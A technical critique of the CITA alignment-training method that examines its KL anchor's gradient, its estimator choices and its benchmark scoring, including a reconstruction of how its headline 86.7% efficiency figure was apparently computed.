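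The KL penalty discourages this kind of side effect. If refusing and helping are the only two answers, the policy's divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats under the strict instruction, where the extra refusals were intended, and 1.52 nats under the permissive instruction, where they were not. The penalty is therefore much larger for the unintended change. This is a good argument for using a KL penalty when the reference model already behaves differently under the two instructions.

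Wanaskar and colleagues also describe the anchor as a budget, meaning that training should fit the preferences as well as it can while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. They argue that without the limit, training may settle on a policy that fits some instructions by sacrificing others.

They give this budget a geometric interpretation. For small changes in the weights θ, the divergence is approximately quadratic:

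KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ stands for the reference's weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the model's answer probabilities. The formula has no constant or linear term because the divergence is zero at θ₀, which is also its minimum. If the preference loss is treated as linear near θ₀, with gradient g, the combined loss is lowest at

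θ − θ₀ = −(1/λ) F⁻¹ g.

On this account, training changes the weights less in directions that strongly affect the answers, and the behaviours for different instructions all stay near the reference. Multiplying by F⁻¹ could reduce interference because, when two instructions have similar effects on the model, the directions that distinguish them have little influence on its answers, and F⁻¹ magnifies movement in those directions.

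Finally, DPO's β determines both how sharply the model learns preferences and how far it moves from the reference, so a developer who wants a policy closer to the reference has to accept weaker preference learning. A separate λ lets the developer adjust the two independently, which HyPO also allows but DPO does not. Wanaskar and colleagues suggest that this allows a high β for sharp preferences, but they chose 0.107 for CITA after a search, close to the 0.1 they used for DPO.

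### Interference requires shared weights

If a policy had a separate, freely adjustable distribution for every combination of instruction and request, the loss would split into a separate problem for each combination. Fitting the strict pairs would then have no effect on the permissive distribution, with or without a KL penalty. The argument for the penalty therefore depends on how a network with shared weights learns, which we can't determine from the loss function alone.

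Interference is plausible in practice. Wanaskar and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the changes for every instruction shared the same small added matrices. CoSAlign had weaker control with LoRA, which suggests that limited capacity can hinder switching between behaviours but doesn't show that interference was the cause.

Interference can also slow learning from flipped pairs. Suppose one training step on the strict pair raises the log-odds of refusing by 1 under the strict instruction and by 0.99 under the permissive one. A step on the permissive pair then lowers them by 0.99 under the strict instruction and by 1 under the permissive one. The net changes are only +0.01 and −0.01. If the steps alternate, the model's behaviour swings back and forth, which fits what Wanaskar and colleagues call "brittle oscillations". Both net changes are in the right direction, though, so training on balanced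 pairs would still slowly separate the two behaviours. An anchor to the reference model might reduce the swings, but if the reference doesn't already switch behaviour with the instruction, the anchor also opposes the separation.

On flipped pairs, the preference term discourages collapse even without the anchor (λ = 0), because a policy that ignores the instruction has an average loss of at least 0.693.

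The anchor could help more where flipped pairs are missing, because it needs only an instruction and a request, not labelled answers. In the example where strict training spilled over, a developer could add the same request under the permissive instruction to the anchor's data. The anchor would then penalise the extra refusals, even if nobody had compared answers under that instruction. CITA doesn't do this, since its anchor covers the same instructions and requests as its preference pairs.

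### The approximation and the size of λ

The best setting Wanaskar and colleagues found for the instruction-conditioned model was λ = 0.000235. This makes the factor 1/λ in the step above about 4,300, which is hard to reconcile with an approximation that holds only for small changes.

If the reference gives each of two answers half of the time, and the policy has one adjustable weight, its log-odds of the chosen answer, then F is 0.25. With β = 0.107, the initial gradient of the preference loss is −0.053, so the formula gives a step of about 4,300 × 4 × 0.053, or roughly 900. The table compares the quadratic approximation with the exact divergence.

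| Change in log-odds | Exact KL | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 12.5 |
| 900 | 0.693 | about 100,000 |

The approximation is good for the smallest change but useless for the step given by the formula. The exact divergence levels off at log 2, its maximum in this case.

The exact penalty would hardly restrain this policy either. Whenever the log-odds are above zero, the preference term's gradient towards the chosen answer is more than 900 times as large as the anchor's opposing gradient, so the total loss keeps falling as the policy approaches certainty. Long answers allow divergences much larger than 0.693, but even a divergence of 100 nats would add only 0.0235 to the loss. These figures apply to the written objective, but the search for λ used the anchor in the code.

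Real training doesn't take the step in the formula. Wanaskar and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser that makes many small updates and doesn't compute F⁻¹g. If training starts from the reference, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at first, so the explicit KL penalty has no effect until the first update has moved the policy.

The geometric picture also confuses the distance between the model's weights and the reference's with the difference between the strict and permissive behaviours. The quadratic formula measures only the first. Wanaskar and colleagues describe switching as movement between neighbouring optima, but a finished model has only one set of weights, and changing the instruction changes only its input.

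The paper proposes an optional diagnostic that measures how much the policy's answers under the strict instruction differ from its answers under the permissive one. It is the average of the KL divergences in each direction between the two sets of answers, so a higher value means the behaviours are further apart. The CITA loss has no term that rewards a higher value.

### Two instructions and one reference

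A small example shows what the KL penalty does when the instructions don't share parameters. Under both of two instructions, the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0 under the first instruction, and the rewards are reversed under the second. For each instruction, the policy maximises its average reward minus a weight times its KL divergence from the reference. As in RLHF, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/weight) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

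With a weight of 1, the probability of B under the second instruction is

0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.272 / 1.172 = 0.23.

The last column of the table gives the diagnostic just described, the average KL divergence between the policy's behaviours under the two instructions.

| KL weight | A under first instruction | B under second instruction | Divergence between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
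| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.455 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 3.43 |

With a weight of 1, the model still gives A most of the time under both instructions. B becomes the more likely answer under the second instruction only if exp(1/weight) exceeds 9, which requires a weight below 1/log 9, or about 0.455. Each reduction in the weight moves the two behaviours further apart. The threshold scales with the rewards (doubling the rewards would double the threshold), so these weights are not comparable with CITA's λ.

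The result is very different if the reference model already switches answers with the instruction. Suppose it gives A 90% of the time under the first instruction and B 90% of the time under the second. With the original rewards and a KL weight of 1, the policy gives the rewarded answer 96% of the time under each. If the training data instead wrongly reward A under both instructions, a stronger KL penalty does protect the switching. The policy still gives B 77% of the time under the second instruction with a weight of 1, but only 14% of the time with a weight of 0.25.

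The KL penalty therefore helps the policy keep differences in behaviour between instructions that the reference already has, but makes it harder to learn new ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that this is true beyond the example. If the policy's divergence from the reference is k under some instruction, the probability of refusing under that instruction can differ from the reference's by at most √(k/2). With k = 0.02 under each of two instructions, each refusal rate can move by at most 10 percentage points, so the gap between them can change by at most 20. If the reference's refusal rates differ by 80 points, the policy's must still differ by at least 60, and if the reference ignores the instruction, the policy's can differ by at most 20.

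The argument from a KL budget has the same problem. With the original reference, which favours A under both instructions, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.105 nats under each. A policy that switches perfectly has a divergence of 0.105 nats under the first instruction and 2.303 under the second, an average of 1.204. An average budget of 1 nat would therefore allow the collapsed policy and exclude the perfectly switching one.

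### Shared policies and rehearsal

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used a similar penalty to help policies learn from one another. *Distral* (2017) introduced a method that trains one policy for each task, plus a shared policy intended to capture what the tasks have in common. A KL penalty pulls each task's policy towards the shared one, in the same direction as CITA's anchor. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purpose of KL regularisation in such methods as sharing knowledge across tasks. That purpose differs from keeping behaviours apart, although a shared policy can still allow differences between tasks.

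Distral's shared policy also keeps learning during training, whereas CITA's reference is frozen. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) explains that the penalty discourages any behaviour the shared policy never produces, because the KL divergence then tends to infinity. The penalty on each task policy eases as the shared policy expands during training to roughly cover the behaviour of them all. A frozen reference can't expand, so if it almost never gives the answer that an instruction calls for, that answer is penalised as heavily at the end of training as at the start.

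Wanaskar and colleagues also answer the objection that the reverse KL divergence itself encourages collapse. They argue that an explicit KL term makes the model rehearse its earlier behaviour and so keep a broad range of answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, credits this rehearsal effect to the forward divergence instead, which heavily penalises a policy for abandoning any of the reference's answers. In its experiments, forward KL and another divergence that favours broad coverage raised the share of problems solved, both on the first attempt and within several. Those experiments did not test alignment instructions, and CITA's anchor, as written, uses the reverse divergence. If the reference refuses half of the time, the anchor at CITA's λ adds less than 0.0002 to the loss of a policy that always refuses.

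## Does the KL term in the code penalise drift?

The argument for the anchor holds only if training minimises the KL divergence in CITA's written objective. A program can't compute that divergence exactly for whole answers and has to estimate it. An estimate can be right on average and still move the policy in the wrong direction or not at all. The anchor that Wanaskar and colleagues describe implementing has this fault. Its gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, and minimising it makes the answers in the dataset less probable.

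### Estimating the divergence from samples

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens. Programs instead sample a few answers from the policy, compute a number for each and take the average. The three common choices all depend on the ratio r = π_ref(y | x) / π_θ(y | x):

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

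The first, k1, is the log-ratio. Its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence by definition, but it is negative for any answer that the policy gives less often than the reference does. k2 is never negative, but its average differs from the KL divergence. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. It is also never negative, and its average is exactly the KL divergence because the ratio r averages 1 over the policy's answers.

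Take the earlier policy that refuses 90% of the time, with a reference that refuses half of the time.

| Sampled answer | Policy's probability | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Help | 0.1 | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

k3 is popular because it can vary much less from sample to sample. If the policy refuses 55% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 is then 0.1, twenty times the quantity it estimates, while that of k3 is 0.0007. But the advantage disappears as the policy drifts. At 90% refusals, the standard deviations are 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that k3's variance can even be infinite when the two distributions differ enough.

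Some programs also adjust the estimate. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes an RLHF implementation that replaces negative values of k1 with zero. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate. In the example, the average would rise from 0.368 to 0.529.

### A correct value with a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the value doesn't guarantee a good gradient. Changing the policy's weights affects the average of an estimate k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each answer, and it changes how often the policy gives that answer. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the full gradient as the sum of these effects:

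∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

A program that adds k to the loss computes only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed. A program that subtracts k from the reward, as PPO does, computes only the second term.

For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π_θ(y | x) over the policy's own answers, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The second term is therefore the whole gradient. Subtracting k1 from the reward penalises drift correctly, while adding it to the loss contributes only random noise to the gradient.

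The two-answer example shows how much the placement matters. If the policy's only adjustable weight is its log-odds of refusing, the true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.198. Because this gradient is positive, minimising the divergence makes refusals less frequent and moves the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimate | Gradient when added to the loss | Gradient when subtracted from the reward |
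|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

k2 has the wrong value but gives the right gradient when added to the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds in general, as long as the answers come from the current policy. k3 has the right value but gives the wrong gradient in either position. In the reward, its gradient here is negative, so the supposed penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. Adding k3 to the loss and also subtracting it from the reward gives −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198, which is correct.

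When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient of 0.400 is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). Shah and colleagues show that for longer answers, k3 in the loss behaves like a forward divergence at each token. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, uses k3 this way. Liu and colleagues point out that this multiplies ∇log π_θ by 1 − r, where the correct multiplier is −log r. If an answer has become a million times more probable than under the reference, the multiplier is about 1 instead of 13.8, so the penalty is weak. If it has become a million times less probable, the multiplier is about −1,000,000 instead of −13.8, and a single such sample could cause a huge update.

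### Experiments on the estimators

Shah and colleagues first checked the theory on a tiny model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, for which they could calculate the true gradient. Only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems, with KL weights from 0.05 to 1.

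| Estimate | Placement | Gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

Collapse here means a fall in accuracy on the mathematics problems, not a model ignoring its alignment instruction. Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. With a weight of 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Qwen also did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss than with k3 in the loss alone.

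A KL penalty with a correct gradient doesn't always improve results. Lower KL weights gave better results on the mathematics problems, and in another experiment, on predicting the behaviour of code, training without any KL term did best. The penalty was more useful when the training answers came from older versions of the policy, as they do in large training runs that generate answers and update the model in parallel. In that setting, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

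Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 7,300 mathematics problems. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost the same as with no KL term, even though the KL weight was 0.5. Both k2 and k3 in the loss limited the policy's drift from the reference. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference and the rewards varied less than with k3.

These experiments used problems with checkable solutions, so they don't test preference pairs or switching. They are relevant to CITA because they show that a term can look like a KL penalty, have the right average value, and still fail to restrain the policy.

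The analysis also assumes that the answers come from the current policy. If they come from elsewhere, each answer needs a weight to correct for how often the current policy would have given it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights give each version of the penalty an exact gradient. Shah and colleagues note that weights for whole answers vary widely when the answers are long, which makes the estimate noisy.

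### Comparing the full vocabulary at each token

A program can reduce the noise by using the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of only those of the tokens it sampled. The KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions is then an ordinary sum, which the program can compute exactly and differentiate directly. The divergence over whole answers is the total of these token-level divergences,

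KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎))],

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t and the average runs over answers from the policy. The program still has to sample the beginnings of answers, but not the next token at each position.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng et al., 2024) adds token-level forward divergences, weighted by α, to the DPO loss. The method, TDPO, computes them from the policy's and the reference model's scores for the full vocabulary at every position of the chosen and rejected answers. It generates no new answers, so it measures drift only along each pair of answers in the dataset. *TGDPO* (2025) later compared TDPO with DPO on three chat benchmarks and found very similar scores. *Se-DPO* (2026) also works at the token level but varies the strength of the penalty between positions, so the policy can move further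 from the reference at some tokens than at others. As a result, the normalising terms generally don't cancel between the chosen and rejected answers.

The full comparison uses more memory. Answers in CITA's training data average 187 tokens, and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the program compares about 24 million probabilities from each model for an average answer, whereas k1 needs only 187. Generating new answers mainly adds time. In Wanaskar and colleagues' experiments, DPO took 103 minutes and CITA 120, while PPO, which generates its own answers, took 17 hours. That difference overstates the extra time needed to sample answers for a KL penalty alone, because PPO also scores its answers with a reward model and makes several updates on each batch.

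### The anchor that CITA implemented

CITA uses neither new answers nor the full vocabulary. In an appendix, Wanaskar and colleagues give the following formula for the anchor they implemented, where each mean runs over a batch of preference pairs:

L_anchor = ½ { mean(log [π_θ(y⁺ | I, X) / π_ref(y⁺ | I, X)]) + mean(log [π_θ(y⁻ | I, X) / π_ref(y⁻ | I, X)]) }.

This is k1 in the loss, computed on the dataset's answers instead of the policy's. The reference's log-probabilities are constants, so they disappear when the program takes the gradient. For one pair, this leaves

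∇L_anchor = ½ [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | I, X) + ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | I, X)].

The gradient would be the same with any other frozen reference model. Training moves against the gradient, so the term lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. These updates would cancel on average if the answers were sampled from the policy, as they do for k1, but they generally don't cancel with a fixed set of answers.

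The term also has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. If both answers lose 10 nats of log-probability, the reward margin stays the same and the term falls by 10. A true KL penalty has no effect until the policy has moved away from the reference, but the implemented term usually affects training from the first step.

Wanaskar and colleagues derive the correct gradient elsewhere in their paper. It averages over the policy's own answers and multiplies each ∇log π_θ by a factor that includes the log-ratio. The implemented anchor lacks both features, so the paper's theory doesn't describe this term.

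In the earlier example with three possible answers, Policies A and B have the same DPO loss, but Policy B nearly always gives an answer that nobody rated.

| | KL from reference | Implemented anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.37 | −0.93 |
| Policy B | 1.39 | −3.45 |

A KL penalty favours Policy A, but the implemented anchor favours Policy B, which has drifted further. It therefore encourages likelihood displacement.

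The direction is wrong for a more general reason. If the dataset's answers were typical samples from the reference, the average log-ratio would estimate −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so minimising it would *maximise* the forward divergence. This happens if the reference refuses half of the time and each pair contains one refusal and one helpful answer. The anchor is then −0.511 for a policy that refuses 90% of the time and −1.614 for one that refuses 99% of the time, which are the two policies' forward divergences with the sign reversed.

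The appendix gives a formula but not the code, so the code might include a detail that the formula omits. For example, if the code replaced negative values with zero, the anchor would have no effect whenever the average log-ratio was negative. Even then, the anchor wouldn't penalise the drift in Policies A and B.

### How strong the push is

CITA's loss adds λ times this anchor to the ordinary DPO loss. For a pair with reward margin m, training pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with strength βσ(−m) − λ/2 and the rejected answer's log-probability down with strength βσ(−m) + λ/2. CITA uses β = 0.107 and λ = 0.000235, so λ/2 is about 0.000118.

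| Reward margin | DPO's push, βσ(−m) | Anchor's push, λ/2 | Net push on chosen answer | Net push on rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0535 | 0.000118 | +0.0534 | −0.0536 |
| 7.5 | 0.000059 | 0.000118 | −0.000058 | −0.000177 |

At zero margin, DPO's push is about 455 times as strong as the anchor's. Above a margin of about 6.8, the anchor's push is stronger, and the combined loss makes the chosen answer less probable. At a margin of 7.5, close to the average that CITA reached, the anchor's push is twice as strong as DPO's.

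However, pairs that the model has not yet learned still dominate training. Wanaskar and colleagues report that the model ordered about 89% of pairs correctly. The other 11% have margins of zero or less, where DPO's push is at least 0.0535. DPO's average push over all pairs is therefore at least 0.0059, or 50 times the anchor's. This comparison uses coefficients, not whole gradients, and DPO's pushes on different pairs can partly cancel, while the anchor lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset. Even so, the anchor probably has little influence during most of the training run. Any restraint from the reference model must have come from the DPO term.

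### What a corrected anchor would look like

The most direct correction is to sample new answers from the policy under each instruction and request, then use an estimate with the right gradient. One option is to minimise

E[s(y) log π_θ(y | I, X)], where s(y) = log [π_θ(y | I, X) / π_ref(y | I, X)],

with the program treating s(y) as a fixed number when it takes the gradient. This has the same effect as k1 in the reward. If an answer has become more probable than under the reference, s(y) is positive and the term lowers its probability. If it has become less probable, the term raises it. Adding k2 to the loss for the same sampled answers has the same average gradient. HyPO already combines DPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so this correction would suit CITA's setup, at the cost of generating text during training.

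A less compute-intensive option is to calculate the full-vocabulary divergence at each token of the dataset's answers. This term is never negative, and its gradient depends on the reference. It can detect probability moving to an answer outside the dataset, because that answer must differ from the dataset's answers at some token. If the three answers in the example are single tokens, it gives exactly 0.37 for Policy A and 1.39 for Policy B. For longer answers, it doesn't measure how the policy continues after departing from the dataset's text.

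The smallest change would be to use k2 on the dataset's answers, which means taking half the square of each log-ratio. Averaged over the two answers in the example, this gives 1.09 for Policy A and 6.63 for Policy B, so k2 at least penalises displacement. However, it doesn't estimate the KL divergence, because the answers don't come from the policy. It also directly opposes the preference term. A reward margin of 7.5 requires the two log-ratios to differ by about 70, and even if they are +35 and −35, the k2 term averages 612.5.

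Any of these corrections would need a new search for λ. With λ at 0.000235, the squared term would add 0.14 to the loss in that case, whereas the implemented anchor would add nothing because +35 and −35 cancel. Logging the anchor during training would also help expose a mistake. The average of k1 over enough of the policy's own answers should start at zero and then become positive, so an average that stays well below zero can't be a KL divergence.

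## What did the experiment on instruction switching find?

The experiment by Wanaskar and colleagues could still show whether CITA improves instruction switching more than other methods do, even though the anchor they coded can hardly have kept their model near its reference. They compared CITA with DPO, PPO and GRPO on five benchmarks. CITA scored higher than DPO on three, and DPO scored higher on the other two, including ECLIPTICA, which Wanaskar and colleagues built to measure switching.

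### The ECLIPTICA benchmark

ECLIPTICA keeps the request fixed while varying the instruction, so that changes in the answer can be attributed to the instruction rather than the request. It combines each of 300 prompts with ten types of alignment instruction, for a total of 3,000 test cases. The prompts are short questions on 12 topics, such as whether schools should have dress codes. The instructions ask for answers that are neutral, conservative, liberal, aware of regulations, empathetic, safety-first, educational, concise, professional or creative.

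To find these types, Wanaskar and colleagues took 10,000 human preference pairs and asked five language models to write an instruction for each pair that would make the preferred answer right and the rejected one wrong. They kept a pair if at least three of the five models wrote similar instructions. They grouped the instructions into ten types, and two people rated the wording for clarity, practicality and safety. This ties each type to actual preferences, but some of the instructions are still oddly worded. For example, the "empathetic" instruction for the question about dress codes is "Adopt a tone that supports artists concerned about AI."

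Most of the ten types concern style or emphasis, and no two conflict over whether the model should help with a request or refuse it. In the paper's example, which uses the request about intimidating a neighbour, the model refuses under all ten. A model can therefore do well on ECLIPTICA without changing which requests it helps with.

### The five measures

The other four benchmarks adapt existing datasets. Three of them compare two opposing instructions.

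| Benchmark | Instructions | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPTICA | Ten types | Fidelity × Shift | 1 |
| TruthfulQA | Admit uncertainty / answer confidently | Rate of hedging under the first minus the second | 1 |
| Conditional Safety | Refuse anything potentially harmful / only clear dangers | Absolute difference in refusal rates | 1 |
| Length Control | At least 200 words / at most 50 | Average length under the first divided by the second | Above 4 |
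| LITMUS | One general safety instruction | Alignment Quality Index | None given |

On ECLIPTICA, Fidelity measures how well an answer suits its instruction, and Shift measures how much the answers to one prompt differ between instructions. A program computes both from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The score is the product of the two, so a Fidelity of 0.6 and a Shift of 0.6 give 0.36, but so do 0.4 and 0.9. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a model is faithful or merely varies a lot.

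Wanaskar and colleagues define Fidelity both as an answer's similarity to the expected style and as the probability that a classifier picks the right instruction. The second definition doesn't fit their results. If a model never sees the instruction, the classifier gives the right one an average probability of one in ten, so the score can't exceed 0.1 unless Shift exceeds 1. Yet models that saw no instruction scored between 0.204 and 0.244. The first definition allows such scores, but it means that a model that ignores its instruction gets about 0.2 rather than zero.

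For TruthfulQA, a program looks for 23 signs of uncertainty, such as "maybe". The score measures whether the model hedges when told to, not whether its answers are true.

Conditional Safety detects refusals with a list of 25 phrases. Because the score is an absolute difference, a model that refused more under the permissive instruction would score the same as one that switched correctly. Broken text can also raise the score. In the neighbour example, DPO's permissive answer only repeated part of its instruction, and a search for refusal phrases would probably count that as compliance. Wanaskar and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure the quality of permissive answers. They suggest multiplying it by the share of those answers that are harmless, but their results do not include this adjustment. With it, a model with a refusal gap of 0.49 would score 0.29 if 40% of its permissive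 answers were harmful.

LITMUS doesn't test instruction switching because it has only one instruction. Its Alignment Quality Index averages two measures of how clearly a model's answers form separate clusters, the Calinski–Harabasz and Xie–Beni indices. A lower value of the standard Xie–Beni index means better clusters, so the average makes sense only if the researchers inverted that index first, a step their formula doesn't include.

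### Training data in which the safe answer always wins

Wanaskar and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B rather than Meta's chat version. They trained it on data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with safety labels. They kept the roughly 12,000 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and always marked the safe answer as chosen.

Every model was trained in two versions. The "Instruct" version used pairs that each had a system prompt naming the types of harm the request might involve and telling the model to respond safely and helpfully. The "NoInstruct" version used the same pairs without a system prompt.

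These instructions never reverse which answer is preferred, so a model can fit every pair while ignoring the system prompt. The system prompts also never include instructions to give short answers, confident answers or answers in any of the ten ECLIPTICA styles. (In an FAQ at the end of the paper, the researchers mention ten instruction types in training, which doesn't match their description of the data.) Any switching in the tests must therefore come from abilities the pretrained model already had, or from a general tendency to follow system prompts. The experiment doesn't test the central idea of CITA's written objective, that the instruction determines which answer is preferred.

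All of the models first went through supervised fine-tuning on the safe answers. DPO, PPO and GRPO each continued from there. CITA instead continued from the finished DPO model, which also served as its frozen reference, and made another pass over the same dataset. So the Instruct version of CITA is the Instruct version of DPO with an extra stage of training.

### The scores

The researchers tested each Instruct model with the benchmark's instructions and each NoInstruct model with the user's request alone.

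| Model | ECLIPTICA | TruthfulQA | Conditional Safety | Length ratio | LITMUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, NoInstruct | 0.217 | −0.006 | 0.015 | 0.987 | 18.0 |
| DPO, Instruct | 0.389 | −0.005 | 0.489 | 1.117 | 11.8 |
| PPO, NoInstruct | 0.241 | −0.026 | 0.007 | 0.983 | 40.8 |
| PPO, Instruct | 0.379 | −0.009 | 0.303 | 1.069 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, NoInstruct | 0.244 | −0.034 | 0.020 | 1.008 | 24.6 |
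| GRPO, Instruct | 0.385 | 0.011 | 0.325 | 1.100 | 31.5 |
| CITA, NoInstruct | 0.204 | −0.040 | 0.009 | 0.977 | 28.6 |
| CITA, Instruct | 0.367 | 0.013 | 0.400 | 1.141 | 55.0 |

CITA has the lowest ECLIPTICA score of the four Instruct models, but all four scores are within 0.022 of one another, so the training method probably made little difference on this benchmark.

The difference on Conditional Safety is larger. DPO's refusal rates under the two instructions differ by 49 percentage points, and CITA's by 40. With 1,000 prompts under each instruction, the standard error of the difference between those two gaps is at most about 3 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain DPO's lead. Chance differences between training runs could still explain it, as could broken text that the program mistook for compliance.

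A model that behaved the same way under every instruction would have a refusal gap near zero. DPO's gap was 49 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference training collapses across instructions unless it has an explicit anchor. CITA started from this DPO model, and its extra training stage reduced the refusal gap by 9 points, slightly lowered the ECLIPTICA score, and raised the other three scores.

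Two of those three gains are tiny. CITA's answers were 14% longer when it was instructed to write at least 200 words than when it was limited to 50 (a length ratio of 1.141), and DPO's were 12% longer. Wanaskar and colleagues state that every model failed this test.

On TruthfulQA, CITA's score of 0.013 is too small to distinguish from noise. The NoInstruct models saw only the question, so their input was the same in both conditions and their true score is zero. But the researchers sampled answers at random (with a temperature of 0.7), and these models' four measured scores ranged from −0.006 to −0.040. Three of them are further from zero than CITA's. All four are negative, which would happen by chance only one time in sixteen, so the scoring may also have some other fault.

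The large gain on LITMUS, from 11.8 to 55.0, suggests that the extra stage changed how the model represents its answers. However, the index has no natural unit, and PPO reached 40.8 without any instructions.

### Where the 86.7% comes from

The paper's headline result is an "instruction-alignment efficiency" of 86.7% for CITA, against 56.1% for DPO, 36.1% for GRPO and 20.4% for PPO. To calculate it, Wanaskar and colleagues first subtract each NoInstruct score from the corresponding Instruct score. They write that they then divide each difference by its maximum possible value and average the results over the five benchmarks.

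That can't be what they did. The maximum on ECLIPTICA is 1 and CITA's difference is 0.162, so it would get about 16% there, and only 5% on TruthfulQA. A different calculation comes very close to all four published figures. On each benchmark, give 10% to the method with the smallest difference and 100% to the one with the largest, and place the others in proportion:

percentage = 10 + 90 × (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

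where d is a method's difference. On ECLIPTICA, the smallest difference is PPO's 0.138 and the largest is DPO's 0.172. CITA therefore gets 10 + 90 × 0.024/0.034, or 73.5%.

| Difference and resulting percentage | DPO | PPO | GRPO | CITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPTICA | 0.172: 100 | 0.138: 10 | 0.141: 17.9 | 0.162: 73.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.001: 10 | 0.017: 37.2 | 0.045: 84.7 | 0.054: 100 |
| Conditional Safety | 0.475: 100 | 0.295: 10 | 0.304: 14.5 | 0.391: 58.0 |
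| Length Control | 0.130: 60.8 | 0.086: 10 | 0.092: 16.9 | 0.164: 100 |
| LITMUS | −6.2: 10 | 2.7: 34.6 | 6.9: 46.2 | 26.4: 100 |
| Average | 56.2 | 20.4 | 36.0 | 86.3 |
| Published | 56.1 | 20.4 | 36.1 | 86.7 |

Rounding can explain the remaining discrepancy. CITA's difference on ECLIPTICA is 0.163 when calculated from the scores, not 0.162, and using 0.163 raises CITA's average to 86.8%.

The 86.7% therefore shows how CITA compares with three other methods, not how close it comes to perfect switching. CITA gets 100% on Length Control with a ratio of 1.141, far below the target of 4. The averages also depend on which methods are compared. With only CITA and DPO, the better method on each benchmark would get 100% and the other 10%. CITA would then average 64% and DPO 46%, which would cut the gap from about 30 points to 18 without any change to either model.

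The result is different when we measure progress towards the targets. If we leave out LITMUS, which has no target, and count a length ratio of 1 as 0% and a ratio of 4 as 100%, the Instruct version of CITA averages 20.7% and the Instruct version of DPO averages 22.8%.

Wanaskar and colleagues also report that CITA adapts 54 times as strongly as DPO on TruthfulQA. This figure is CITA's difference of 0.054 divided by DPO's 0.001. About three quarters of CITA's difference comes from subtracting its NoInstruct model's score of −0.040, which should have been zero.

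*Swiss Knife*, an undated plan for a follow-up project from Pragya Lab, which is run by or includes one of the paper's authors, aims for more than 90% on the same measure and treats CITA's headline score of 86.7% as fixed. But if a new method extended the range on any benchmark, CITA's percentage there would change, so the new method's score would not be comparable with 86.7%.

### Removing the anchor

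The most direct evidence for the anchor is an ablation, an experiment that varies or removes one component. Wanaskar and colleagues describe CITA's training as unstable without the anchor, marginal at λ = 0.00005 and stable at every higher setting.

| λ | ECLIPTICA score | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 0.22 | 3.8 |
| 0.00005 | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 6.2 |
| 0.00023 | 0.37 | 7.5 |
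| 0.0005 | 0.34 | 6.8 |
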